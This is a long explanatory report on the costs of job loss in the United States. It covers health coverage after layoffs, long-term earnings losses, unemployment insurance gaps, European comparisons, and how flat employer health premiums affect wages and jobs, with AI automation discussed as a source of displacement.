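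The measures differ too. Agarwal and Sommers compared coverage at two points in time, so a worker who was uninsured for five months in between and then found a job with a health plan could count as insured at both. If that worker had broken a leg during the gap, they would have had to pay the whole bill. The sample also included people who left jobs, and many had no insurance beforehand, while Nishiyama included only people who lost jobs they had held for a year or more. Agarwal and Sommers's result is more useful for a part-time cook who could get Medicaid for the first time than for an insurance clerk with a family plan.

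The two 2026 papers roughly agree. Nishiyama found that job-based coverage was down 17 points after a year and Medicaid was up 8, leaving about 9 points that Medicaid did not replace, which is close to Schaller and Zerpa's 10. This subtraction is rough, because people can have more than one kind of insurance and the estimates are imprecise. Still, the most reasonable reading is that the ACA prevented a substantial part of the insurance loss, perhaps a third or more, and that Sommers went too far in telling Congress it was "a highly effective safety net" for people who lose their jobs.

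Sommers reported a survey analysis in which 3.3 million adults lost job-based insurance early in the pandemic, between April and July 2020, and 1.9 million became uninsured. The analysis had no pre-pandemic figures for comparison. Medicaid enrollment rose by nearly 2.3 million from February to May 2020, so the program covered many people who lost insurance, but not all of them.

Nishiyama also looked at workers who lost jobs in 2011 and 2012. Their job-based coverage had fallen by 28 percentage points after three months, compared with 20 in the later group, but after a year the two losses were almost the same. In the earlier group, coverage began to fall two months before the layoff, perhaps because struggling companies first cut hours or made their plans more expensive. The later group showed no decline before the layoff, possibly because the ACA required larger employers to keep offering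 affordable coverage. Nishiyama calls this explanation speculative, since other conditions also changed between the two periods.

### What has changed since those studies

Nishiyama's data and those of Agarwal and Sommers end in 2016, and the rules for marketplace tax credits have changed twice since then. In 2021 Congress made the credits larger and removed the upper income limit, so that nobody had to pay more than 8.5 percent of income for a benchmark plan. Those enhanced credits expired at the end of 2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the House passed an extension in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

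With an income of $132,480 a year, the clerk's family would have paid at most about $938 a month in premiums under the old rule and now pays $2,000. With an income of $99,480, it would have paid about $517 a month and now pays $826.

CMS, the federal agency that runs HealthCare.gov, counted 23.1 million people who chose a marketplace plan or were automatically re-enrolled for 2026, down 5 percent. The number who had paid for coverage fell much further, from 22.1 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* attributes part of the difference to automatic renewals, because the count of sign-ups includes people who then canceled or never paid.

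The government and independent analysts disagree about why enrollment dropped. HHS, the federal health department, attributes the drop to its efforts against fraud and says it stopped 2.9 million people from improperly receiving subsidies. Analysts quoted in Swenson's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026) think higher prices are the more likely cause. Unpaid premiums are consistent with both explanations, because a family that can't afford the bill and a person who never knew about the plan would both leave it unpaid. But surveys have found real people who gave up their insurance. KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026) reports that half of those who returned to the marketplace said their health care costs were "a lot higher". KFF expected enrollment to fall further during the year, possibly to about 17.5 million.

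Hussein (2026) reports in *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period* that average marketplace premiums will rise again in 2027, by 13 percent, and that the increase will affect people without a tax credit most. The family paying $2,000 would pay about $2,260. New rules also restrict financial help for some groups, including many immigrants, and tighten checks on applicants.

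Another change can penalize people who find work again. Applicants for the tax credit have to estimate their income for the year, which is hard for someone who doesn't know whether they will be hired in September. If the estimate is too low, they must repay the excess credit at tax time, and Gaba (2026) warns in *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0* that the repayment is no longer capped. If the clerk takes the credit of $1,174 a month from July to December and a new job pushes the family's income for the year above $128,600, the family would owe about $7,000.

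In some ways this brings the marketplace back to the rules of 2014 to 2016, when credits also stopped at 400 percent of the poverty level. Nishiyama's finding that few displaced workers bought their own insurance is therefore a better guide to 2026 than to 2023. The study does not show whether more displaced workers used the marketplace while the larger credits were available.

Medicaid will soon be less dependable for people out of work. Under the budget law Congress passed in 2025, expansion states must require many adults to do 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, or have an income of at least $580 a month. The requirement starts in January 2027, though some states may get more time. The law exempts several groups, including parents of children aged 13 or under, such as the clerk with two young children, but a displaced worker of 50 with no children at home would usually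 have to meet the requirement.

A recent layoff need not block a first Medicaid application, because states will look at what applicants did in the one to three months before they applied, and someone who has just lost a full-time job can show enough work hours. But states must recheck eligibility every six months, and looking for a job alone does not count as a qualifying activity. Unemployment benefits run out at about the same point in most states, so a person still searching could lose both Medicaid and unemployment benefits. Under the same law, people who lose Medicaid for failing the work requirement cannot get a marketplace tax credit.

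The law also limits Medicaid's coverage of past bills to one month before the application, down from three, for adults covered by the expansion. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that the work requirement would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034, though most of them will not be displaced workers.

The 12.5-point rise in Medicaid coverage that Nishiyama found in expansion states came before any of these rules, so it may overstate how much the program will help people who lose their jobs from 2027 on. Agarwal and Sommers's finding that job loss did not raise the uninsured rate is even less reliable as a forecast, because it depended on gains in both Medicaid and marketplace coverage.

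### Insurance after a layoff in Germany and Japan

Germany and Japan also link health insurance to work, but people who are laid off there do not have to choose between paying the full price and going uninsured.

Most German employees belong to a sickness fund, a nonprofit insurer that charges a percentage of pay, which the worker and the employer share. Under the country's Social Code, a worker who loses a job and draws unemployment benefit stays insured, and the Federal Employment Agency pays the full contribution. Children, and a spouse with little or no income, remain covered at no extra charge. The agency gets this money mainly from the unemployment insurance contributions of employees and their employers.

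In Germany, unemployment benefit lasts up to a year for most workers under 50. After that, the state still pays the health insurance contributions of people who qualify for basic income support. Those who do not qualify, for instance because a partner earns too much, can often join the partner's insurance for free. Otherwise they have to pay for their own.

Japan is closer to the United States, because a layoff ends membership in the employer's plan. The worker can keep that plan for up to two years by paying both the employee's and the employer's share of the premium, much as under COBRA. A person with a low income can join a relative's job-based plan without an extra premium. Everyone else joins National Health Insurance, which local governments run and which cannot turn people away. Membership and premiums both start from the day the old coverage ended, even if the worker registers late.

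National Health Insurance premiums depend on the previous year's income, so they would be a heavy burden for someone who has just lost a good salary. Since 2010, local governments have counted only 30 percent of the previous year's wages when setting premiums for people who lost their jobs involuntarily. These workers still pay a premium, and taxes and other insurance funds cover much of the remaining cost. Patients generally pay 30 percent of the cost of their care, as most employed people do, up to a monthly limit.

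## What displaced workers earn afterwards, and why skill pay gaps matter

Even a family that keeps its health insurance after a layoff has less money to live on. The worker loses wages while looking for a job, and the new job often pays less than the old one. For people who had been with their old employer for years, the lower pay usually costs far more than the months without work, and it can last for decades.

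### How researchers measure the loss

The simplest way to measure lost earnings is to compare a worker's pay before and after the layoff, but this leaves out the raises the worker would have received. Pay may also have fallen before the layoff, because struggling companies often cut overtime before they cut jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, compared people who lost jobs with people who kept theirs, and measured how the pay gap between the two groups changed. Most later studies use a similar method.

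The study used pay records that employers in Pennsylvania had filed with the state from 1974 to 1986. Workers counted as displaced if they had at least six years' service and, between 1980 and 1986, left a firm that had shrunk by 30 percent or more from its peak in the late 1970s. Some may have resigned, but most people who leave a firm that has shrunk that much have lost their jobs. The table gives average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for those who left in the last three months of 1981.

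| Period | Lost their jobs in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned $2,804 less than other workers in the 1970s, so the layoff did not cause that part of the gap. By 1986 the annual gap had grown by about $5,200, which is the estimated loss. Comparing only the displaced workers' own earnings before and after the layoff would put the loss at about $2,100, because it ignores the raises that other workers received in the meantime.

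The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the layoffs. That assumption fails if employers lay off people whose pay was going to stagnate anyway. Jacobson and his colleagues tested for this by letting each worker's pay follow its own trend, and the estimated losses were slightly larger.

### What the American studies found

Across all 6,435 displaced workers in the Pennsylvania sample, earnings were about 40 percent below the expected level in the first year and about 25 percent below it in the fifth. Earnings hardly recovered after the third year. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that unemployment could explain at most a quarter of the total loss up to retirement. The rest came from lower earnings in later jobs.

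Earnings losses depended heavily on where people found new work. After five years, factory workers who left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less than expected, compared with 17 percent less for those who found a job in the same narrow industry. Even the smaller loss is large for people doing similar work nearby. Some of their skills may have been useful only to the old firm, or the old firm may have paid above the market rate, for instance because of a union. Some employers also underpay new staff and make up for it with higher pay later, which workers who lose their jobs mid-career never receive.

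Workers from finance, insurance and real estate had the smallest long-term loss. They lost 18 percent of their earnings in the first year but 3.5 percent in the fifth, though the group had only 183 people. Jacobson and his colleagues suggested that financial skills may transfer easily between employers, and that these industries were growing, so similar jobs were available. Office workers whose jobs are now exposed to AI may not recover as well, because automation could weaken both advantages. If most insurers buy the same claims software, a clerk's skills lose value at all of them at about the same time.

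Pennsylvania was an unusually bad place to lose a job in the early 1980s, when the western half of the state had double-digit unemployment. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, used similar records from Connecticut and found smaller losses, of more than 30 percent at first and up to 15 percent six years later. In both states the losses were concentrated among people who drew unemployment insurance, and they made up an unusually large share of the Pennsylvania sample. Workers who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession were earning 16 percent less than comparable workers after five years.

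The Pennsylvania estimate also leaves out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms, because they never again had earnings in the state's records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, and others had probably stopped working. Counting all of them as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the estimated loss.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to produce national estimates of what men lost after mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. The men were 50 or younger and had worked for the same firm for at least three years. Their losses over 20 years, discounted by 5 percent a year because money lost later matters less than money lost now, averaged 1.7 years of pay from the old job, or about 12 percent of what they would have earned over the period. The average for women was 1.5 years of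 pay.

The losses depended heavily on the state of the economy. Men who lost jobs when the unemployment rate was below 5 percent lost about one year of pay, compared with 2.8 years when the rate was 8 percent or more. Earnings recovered somewhat over time, but the men whose pay fell more at first stayed further behind.

By this pattern, a worker who lost a job in November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0 percent, would lose about a year's pay over two decades. The actual loss may be larger, because low unemployment in the past usually came with plenty of hiring, and in 2026 it did not. The forecast loss would be much larger if companies wait until the next downturn to make their automation layoffs, as Goldman Sachs economists think they tend to do.

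Researchers disagree about how much losing a job outside a recession reduces people's long-term earnings. A Connecticut study by Couch, Nicholas Jolly and Placzek, reported in UConn Today, found negligible losses. Davis and von Wachter found that 10 to 20 years later, such workers were still earning about 10 percent less than expected. Their result deserves more weight because it is national and covers many industries and 25 years of layoffs, while Connecticut is one small and fairly rich state.

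Davis and von Wachter's estimate also holds up well against the objection that employers lay off their weaker staff. Research they drew on compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, so an employer's choice of whom to lay off could not distort the comparison. The results were very similar. The estimated loss was about a quarter smaller, but still large, when the comparison group also included people who left their jobs for other reasons.

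### When the old skill is worth less

The studies so far cover layoffs of every kind, including those from falling sales or foreign competition. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimated that 45 percent of the earnings loss comes from technology.

The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* summarises a study that measured technological change by counting how often online job advertisements asked for computer and software skills. Occupations where these requirements rose quickly between 2007 and 2017 counted as highly exposed. The study matched this measure to a federal survey of displaced workers, which records each person's occupation and pay before and after the layoff. The summary reports that people from the most exposed occupations had the largest pay losses, and that those who left such occupations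 account for the pattern.

Suppose an accounting clerk loses a job after 15 years at a small firm. Other firms are still hiring accounting clerks, but they now want people who can run a particular software system. The clerk can't, and takes a lower-paid job as a receptionist, where the old skills are still good enough. Even if the layoff had nothing to do with software, the technology had been lowering the clerk's value to other employers for years, and the clerk found out only when looking for a new job.

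Braxton and Taska's estimate describes occupations that survived but came to require new skills, so it doesn't measure how much automation costs the people it displaces. Retraining is a reasonable response to new skill requirements, but if software takes over most of an occupation, there may be few jobs left to retrain for. The estimate's data also end before language models arrived. The survey behind it relies on people's memories of their old wages, which tends to make losses look smaller than they do in employers' records.

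How much pay a displaced worker loses also depends on their next best job. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, studied routine occupations as they declined. Generalists, whose next best option was nearly as good as their current job, tended to leave, and their wages grew about as fast as those of similar workers elsewhere. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their wages fell behind. They were right to think that leaving would cost them a lot of money, but specialists who are laid off can't choose to stay.

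### How a wide pay gap deepens the fall

The college wage premium is the percentage by which the earnings of workers with a college degree exceed those of workers without one. Among Americans who worked full-time all year, it rose from 47 percent in 1977 to 90 percent in 2019. Part of the increase may come from the cost of health insurance, because an employer pays about as much to insure a receptionist as an engineer.

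In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median weekly pay was $1,543 for people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, 66 percent more than the $930 for those with only a high school diploma. This gap is smaller than the earlier 90 percent figure partly because it leaves out doctors, lawyers and others with advanced degrees, so it doesn't show that the gap has shrunk.

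In 1980, the pay premium for skill in several other rich countries was fairly close to the American one. Since then, the premium has roughly doubled in the United States, while most other countries have had much smaller increases. The American premium is now higher than in any other country with comparable data, including the United Kingdom.

Wide pay gaps between skill levels matter to people whose skills have lost their value because their next job may pay much less. Suppose an employer automates the job of an office worker earning $80,000, about the median for someone with a bachelor's degree. After six months of searching, the worker's best offer is $48,000, about the median for someone with a high school diploma. Assume that both salaries would only have kept up with inflation over the next ten years.

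| Loss over ten years | Lower band pays $48,000 | Lower band pays $64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without a wage | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Nine and a half years at lower pay | $304,000 | $152,000 |
| Total | $344,000 | $192,000 |

In the first case, the worker loses more than four years' worth of the old salary, and nearly 90 percent of that loss comes after they find a new job. In the second case, the worker lives in a country where the office job pays only 25 percent more than the lower band. They are unemployed for just as long but lose $152,000 less. Neither total includes the employer's contribution to a health plan, so an American who moves to a job without a health plan loses even more.

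Most displaced workers don't lose this much. A graduate in a job that doesn't require a degree often earns more than the typical worker with a high school diploma, and many people recover part of their lost pay. The average loss in the national study was 1.7 years of pay over two decades, after discounting. But the pay cut for the Pennsylvania workers who left manufacturing was close to 40 percent five years later.

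### What unemployment insurance covers

Unemployment insurance stops once a person finds work, so it doesn't make up for lower pay in the next job. If the office worker in the example drew the average benefit for 26 weeks, it would cover 31 percent of the $40,000 lost during the search and less than 4 percent of the total lost over ten years.

States set the amount and duration of unemployment benefits, within federal rules. Most aim to replace about half of previous pay, but a weekly maximum lowers that share for people with good salaries. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, benefits in Florida, Arizona and some other states come to less than 15 percent of the average weekly wage. The usual limit is 26 weeks, but Massachusetts pays for up to 30, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. If a state paid 15 percent of the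 old wage for 12 weeks, the office worker would get about $2,800 in total.

A federal program can add 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but its conditions are so strict that it has rarely helped much in recessions. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times. These depend on a national emergency, so the closure of a claims department in an otherwise strong economy won't lead to one.

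Many people can't wait for a good offer. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37 percent of adults said they could not cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. Someone in that position may have to take the first job available, which can lower their pay for years. When North Carolina cut the size and duration of its unemployment benefits in 2013, people found jobs that matched them less well and paid less. Contrary to what critics argue, a study of California from 2000 to 2020 found that generous benefits did little to keep people from looking for work.

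People who have never held a steady job get no unemployment insurance. Applicants generally need a record of earnings over about 12 months, which excludes nearly all new graduates and many people returning to work after an illness, caring for a relative or prison. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* notes that about 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024. Payroll data on young workers suggest that AI has so far reduced entry-level hiring more than it has caused layoffs, so the program was never designed to help the group with the strongest evidence of harm.

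The program also leaves out most independent contractors and other self-employed people, because employers' payroll taxes fund it. There were about 16.5 million self-employed workers in 2025. Legally, a freelance illustrator who loses their income because clients switch to image software hasn't lost a job. Many part-time workers earn too little to qualify.

Eligible people often don't apply for unemployment benefits because the rules are confusing or the application is difficult. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied. Some of them were probably right that their state would turn them down, so the share of eligible workers who miss out may be smaller.

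In 2020 Congress temporarily opened unemployment benefits to the self-employed and to gig workers, who take short jobs through apps. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent nationally. It was about 90 percent in California but only 25 percent in Florida. The federal government can widen access quickly, but how many people benefit still depends on how each state runs its system.

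### Earnings losses in seven European countries

If American workers lost pay after a layoff mainly because of the American insurance system, workers in countries with universal health coverage should lose much less. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to check this, because it covers seven European countries that all provide medical care whether or not a person has a job.

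The study used the same definitions in every country, because earlier studies had used such different methods that Danish workers seemed to do worse than Italian ones. It followed people aged 50 or younger who had been in a job for at least three years and lost it in a mass layoff or closure, and matched each with a similar worker who had not. The table shows the losses after five years.

| Country | Fall in yearly earnings | Fall in the share with a job | Fall in daily wages of those working |
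|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 12% | 4 points | 4% |
| Sweden | 11% | 4 points | 8% |
| France | 12% | 6 points | 7% |
| Austria | 22% | 9 points | 11% |
| Portugal | 24% | 17 points | 5% |
| Italy | 28% | 18 points | 7% |
| Spain | 33% | 16 points | 16% |

Displaced workers' later earnings differ largely because some find work again and others don't. In Portugal, a displaced worker who finds a new job earns only about 5 percent less per day, but many never find one. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent of people who lost jobs in 2010 had not worked again five years later. Women were more likely than men to leave the workforce permanently, particularly in Italy.

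Moving to an employer that pays everyone less was a major cause of lower wages for those who did find work. Bertheau and his colleagues estimated how much each employer pays above or below others for similar workers. Moves to worse-paying employers explained about a third of the wage loss in Spain, between 40 and 70 percent in most of the other countries, and all of it in Portugal. This supports an explanation that Jacobson and his colleagues offered for Pennsylvania 30 years earlier but could not measure.

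It is harder to say why Denmark and Sweden do better. VATT, the Finnish research institute where one of the researchers works, credits programs that help people train for and find new jobs (*Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*). Bertheau and colleagues point out that Denmark and Sweden also have some of Europe's most generous welfare systems. Sweden also has a much smaller pay gap between graduates and others than the United States does. Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations.

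These figures also don't show that Americans lose more than Europeans. Jacobson and his colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one firm throughout, while the European comparison group could include people who later left their jobs. Bertheau and his colleagues found that using the stricter American comparison group can double the estimated loss. Measured that way, a Danish loss of 12 percent might be close to the 25 percent in Pennsylvania.

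Universal health coverage does not prevent large losses of pay. A Spanish worker whose job disappears can still see a doctor but may lose a third of their normal income for years. Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that even Germany's long-lasting unemployment benefits replace only a modest share of what displaced workers lose.

### People who recover quickly

About half of unemployed Americans find work within three months, but studies that report earnings losses lasting 20 years describe a different group of people. The unemployed include students looking for a first job, people returning to work and people who had held their last job for only a few months. Workers with six or more years' service, like those in the Pennsylvania study, made up only about 18 percent of people displaced in the early 1980s.

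Davis and von Wachter make the same point about their own results. Employers laid off or discharged about 9 million people each quarter in 2011, and many of these job losses, perhaps most, caused little financial hardship. People who move to a new job within the same quarter lose nothing on average, while those out of work longer tend to end up at lower-paying firms. Most job losses are therefore much less damaging than the famous estimates suggest.

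The quick recoveries are less reassuring for people displaced by automation. Goldman's early figures show workers from jobs exposed to AI taking longer than others to find new work. Those who find work quickly may have taken the first job on offer, at much lower pay. And an employer who automates a task usually does so for experienced staff as well as new ones, so the people affected will include some long-serving workers, for whom a layoff is expensive.

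### If AI narrows the pay gap

AI could narrow the gap between pay bands. If software lets someone without a degree do work that used to require one, employers have less reason to pay extra for the degree. Office workers who move to shop or warehouse jobs would then take a smaller pay cut.

Suppose AI lowers the office salary in the earlier example from $80,000 to $64,000 while the lower band stays at $48,000. A worker who loses the office job still ends up earning $48,000. But the standard method would put the yearly loss at $16,000 instead of $32,000, because colleagues who kept their jobs also earn less. Estimated losses from displacement could therefore shrink even though displaced workers are no better off.

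In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues linked patents to individual workers' earnings and found a similar pattern in earlier technologies. Inventions that replaced labor led to lower earnings and more job losses for workers of all kinds. Inventions that helped people do their jobs increased employment and total pay in those occupations, but older and highly paid workers tended to lose pay because the new tools reduced the value of their expertise in the old way of working. An experienced claims clerk could lose pay in the same way without losing the job.

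It would be better if the gap narrowed because pay rose in the lower band. Data center construction is already adding jobs for electricians and other building workers, and a shortage of workers for physical jobs would raise their wages. But if AI pushes as many office workers into physical jobs as Marinescu expects, they will compete with the people already there. Pay in the lower band would then fall, both for displaced office workers and for warehouse workers and shop assistants who had never been exposed to AI.

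## How job-based insurance affects pay, hiring and the freedom to quit

Employers pay about the same for a health plan whatever the worker earns, so some economists think job-based insurance has lowered the pay of workers without degrees and put some of them out of work. It may also make software look cheaper than people, and it gives workers who expect a layoff a reason to stay in their jobs.

### A flat charge on every worker

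In 2019 the average premium for a job-based plan was about $12,000, counting both the employer's and the worker's contributions and averaging over single and family plans. *The Health Wedge and Labor Market Inequality* (Finkelstein, McQuillan and colleagues, 2023) compares this with average full-time pay. The premium equaled about 25 percent of the $50,000 that workers without a four-year degree earned, and 12 percent of the $100,000 that graduates earned. In 1977 it equaled 6 percent of pay for workers without a degree and 4 percent for graduates.

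Health insurance affects an employer's costs like a head tax, the economists' term for a charge of the same amount per worker. Unlike a tax, it isn't collected by a government, and workers get insurance in return. An employer needs two health plans for two people earning $50,000 each, but only one for a person earning $100,000. Most other benefits don't work this way. Life and disability insurance, for example, replace earnings, so they cost less for people who earn less.

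Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman made this argument in a 2019 book. Anne Case and Angus Deaton made it in 2020, calling job-based insurance a "wrecking ball" for less-educated workers. Finkelstein and her colleagues set out to measure the size of the effect, which neither pair had done.

Employers could soften the effect by charging well-paid staff more for the same plan. Federal rules allow this, but few firms do more than sort workers into two or three salary classes. A higher charge would in effect cut pay for the graduates firms compete to hire, and a raise to offset it would be taxable. The managers who design the plans would also pay more.

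### The model, with one worker of each kind

Finkelstein and colleagues built a simple model of the labor market with two kinds of worker, graduates and non-graduates. Employers compete for both, so each worker costs the employer exactly what that worker produces. Call this amount A and the premium P. If employers pay a flat premium for everyone, the wage is what remains:

wage = A − P

The researchers compared this with a system in which a national payroll tax pays for the same insurance. Employers would then pay a percentage of each wage, t, instead of a fixed sum:

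wage = A ÷ (1 + t)

The tax has to raise the same amount of money as before, so the tax rate t times total wages must equal P times the number of workers.

Suppose a non-graduate produces $62,000 a year and a graduate produces $112,000, and each has a $12,000 health plan. Their wages are then $50,000 and $100,000. To fund both plans, a payroll tax must raise $24,000 from total wages of $150,000, which takes a rate of 16 percent.

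| | Non-graduate | Graduate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to the employer | $62,000 | $112,000 | 1.81 |
| Wage with a flat $12,000 premium | $50,000 | $100,000 | 2.00 |
| Wage with a 16 percent payroll tax | $53,448 | $96,552 | 1.81 |

Both workers have the same insurance as before, and neither costs the employer more. The graduate now pays $15,448 toward the two plans and the non-graduate $8,552, so $3,448 a year of the cost has moved from the non-graduate to the graduate. The flat premium widened the wage gap because subtracting the same amount from two unequal numbers raises the ratio between them, and a larger premium raises it more.

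The model also covers who works at all. People take a job if the wage and insurance are worth more to them than the costs of working, such as time and childcare. These costs differ from person to person and are spread evenly over a range about $317,000 wide, which the researchers calculated from actual employment rates. An extra $1,000 in wages therefore brings about 0.3 percent of a group into work.

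### What the full model estimates

The full version differs from the example in two ways. Only about two-thirds of full-time workers have a plan from their own employer, so the average charge per worker is $7,758 instead of $11,764. Graduates and non-graduates also can't fully replace each other, so each extra non-graduate a firm hires is worth slightly less to it.

The next table gives the estimates for people aged 25 to 64 in 2019. The last column keeps the flat premium but reduces it to match Canada's level of health spending, which was 10.8 percent of national income, compared with 16.8 percent in the United States.

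| | Actual | Payroll tax | Canadian spending level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay, non-graduates | $50,179 | $51,839 | $52,919 |
| Average pay, graduates | $96,304 | $94,123 | $99,044 |
| College wage premium | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Non-graduates in full-time work | 61.6% | 62.1% | 61.6% |
| Graduates in full-time work | 76.2% | 75.5% | 76.2% |

With a payroll tax of about 11 percent, the college wage premium would have been 11 percent lower, falling from 92 to 82 percent. Graduates would have earned about $2,200 less, a drop of 2 percent, and non-graduates about $1,700 more, a gain of 3 percent.

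The often-quoted gain of nearly 500,000 jobs counts only full-time, year-round jobs held by non-graduates. Graduates would hold about 409,000 fewer such jobs, because their wages would fall and some would stop working. The total would rise by only about 87,000, so the payroll tax would mostly change who works and how much they earn.

Replacing flat insurance premiums with a payroll tax would have cut the college wage premium by 10 to 13 percent, depending on assumptions about how readily people take jobs and how easily firms swap workers with and without degrees. The cut would have been 16 percent if every full-time worker had held a plan. If the payroll tax had been in place since 1977, the college wage premium would have grown by 36 points instead of 45, so flat insurance premiums account for about a fifth of its rise.

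If health spending fell to Canadian levels, the average charge per worker would fall by about $2,740, and wages would rise by that amount. That is 5 percent of a non-graduate's pay and 3 percent of a graduate's, so the college wage premium would fall from 92 to 87 percent. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that workers value a dollar of insurance as much as a dollar of wages, in which case employment stays the same. If they value it at 75 cents, employment rises by about 0.2 percentage points among both graduates and non-graduates.

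Finkelstein and her colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of robots. In their model, the payroll tax raises non-graduates' employment by half a percentage point. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the robot boom lowered employment by about 0.4 points in local comparisons and about 0.2 points nationally. The way Americans pay for health insurance may therefore have reduced employment among people without degrees about as much as industrial robots did. Because the insurance estimate comes from a model and the robot effect was measured, the comparison can show only that the two are similar in size.

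The model explains much less about men. The share of men without degrees working full time fell by 4.3 percentage points between 1977 and 2019, and a payroll tax would have reduced that fall by only 0.4 points. The largest gains would have gone to women without degrees, who earn the least.

### What the critics said

Cutler (2023), one of two economists who published responses alongside the study, argued in *Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance and the Growth of Inequality* that the researchers should have measured total compensation instead of wages. In the example above, the graduate's wage is twice the non-graduate's, but with the $12,000 plans included the graduate receives only 1.81 times as much. Health benefits make total pay more equal than wages, and pensions make it less equal. Measuring total compensation changes the size of the gap, but it does not remove the effect of the payroll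 tax, which would still move $3,448 from the graduate to the non-graduate.

Cutler's more serious objection is that, in the model, every extra dollar of insurance cost comes out of the same worker's wage. There is little evidence on whether this happens with a flat charge, and the few studies that support it are old. Pay depends partly on which firm a person works for, not only on what the person produces. Employers also seem to care a great deal about medical costs, which would be odd if they could pass all of them on to workers.

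If wages are slow to fall, an employer facing higher premiums has to save money in some other way, and the easiest may be to employ fewer people. The model then overstates how much wages fall and understates how many jobs are lost.

Deaton (2023), whose book with Case had made the same argument, mostly questioned the measurements. The study pooled men and women, although women's pay had grown faster for most of the period. It also used a price index that shows less inflation than the usual one, which makes non-graduates' pay growth look larger. The index doesn't affect the gap between the two groups, since it changes both groups' pay by the same percentage. The share of adults with a degree also rose from 21 percent in 1990 to 38 percent in 2022, which makes the comparison with 1977 less certain, though Deaton thought the effect on the gap could go either way.

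Both critics said that the model leaves out what employers do to avoid the premium. Deaton described executives at a large company who learned that premiums would rise 40 percent the next year, so they brought in consultants and outsourced everything they could. Few large American companies now employ their own cleaners, drivers or security guards, and many of those had been good jobs. Deaton's story is an anecdote, but the model rules out this kind of response because its firms can't outsource work, use more part-timers or drop their plans.

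The researchers acknowledge this and also point out that a real payroll tax would have to cover people who now have no insurance, so the rate would be higher than 11 percent. Their results are much better read as an estimate of how much flat premiums matter than as a forecast of what a reform would do.

### Whether higher premiums cause layoffs

*Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (Brot-Goldberg, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses hospital mergers to study whether insurance costs destroy jobs. More than 1,000 mergers took place between 2000 and 2020, among about 5,000 hospitals. A merged hospital often charges more, for reasons unrelated to how well local employers are doing. Comparing firms with high and low premiums would not answer the question, because a thriving firm may offer a better plan to attract staff.

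A 1 percent increase in health care prices lowers both payroll and employment by an estimated 0.4 percent at employers outside health care. Equitable Growth's *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses* estimates that a hospital merger that raises prices by 5 percent eliminates 203 jobs and $32 million in wages. That is about $158,000 per lost job, far more than most of these workers earned in a year, so people who kept their jobs probably lost pay too.

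When premiums rise, the workers most likely to lose their jobs are those earning between $20,000 and $100,000, according to Advisory Board (2024), a health care research firm. Above that range, the premium is a small part of what a worker costs. Below it, many workers have Medicaid, so their employers don't pay for their insurance. The claims clerk on $70,000 falls within the range.

In a revised version of their paper, Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that payroll falls by more than a dollar for every dollar that higher prices add to costs. This fits Cutler's doubts about wages, but it may also happen because workers get no extra care when a merged hospital raises its prices, so the increase acts as a pure tax. The effect on jobs may be smaller when higher premiums pay for new treatments that workers value.

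In *How Do Health Insurance Costs Affect Firm Labor Composition and Technology Investment?*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2023) studied premium increases from a different source. Health insurers that have recently lost money tend to raise their premiums, including for employers that had nothing to do with the losses. Using tax and Census records for 2012 to 2019, the researchers found that a 10 percent increase in a firm's premiums reduces its workforce by 2 to 3 percent, or about five to eight workers at the study's average firm of 270.

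Most of the fall came from people leaving, and hiring hardly changed. Lower-paid workers were more likely than better-paid colleagues to leave and to be unemployed afterwards, which suggests that they weren't all moving to better jobs. The records don't show who resigned and who was laid off, though. Some people may have quit because the firm raised their share of the premium.

Employment fell only where insurance was a large part of labor costs, and mainly in counties with low unemployment. Gao and her colleagues expected this difference between counties. Employers can't easily pass the cost on to workers who could leave for other jobs, but when jobs are scarce, workers may have to pay more for their plans.

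The estimate of 2 to 3 percent probably overstates what happens when premiums rise everywhere at once. A worker who leaves a firm with an expensive insurer can move to one with a cheaper insurer, and the national total stays the same. The study also excluded unionized firms and firms that pay medical bills from their own funds, and KFF's survey shows that most covered workers are in self-funded plans.

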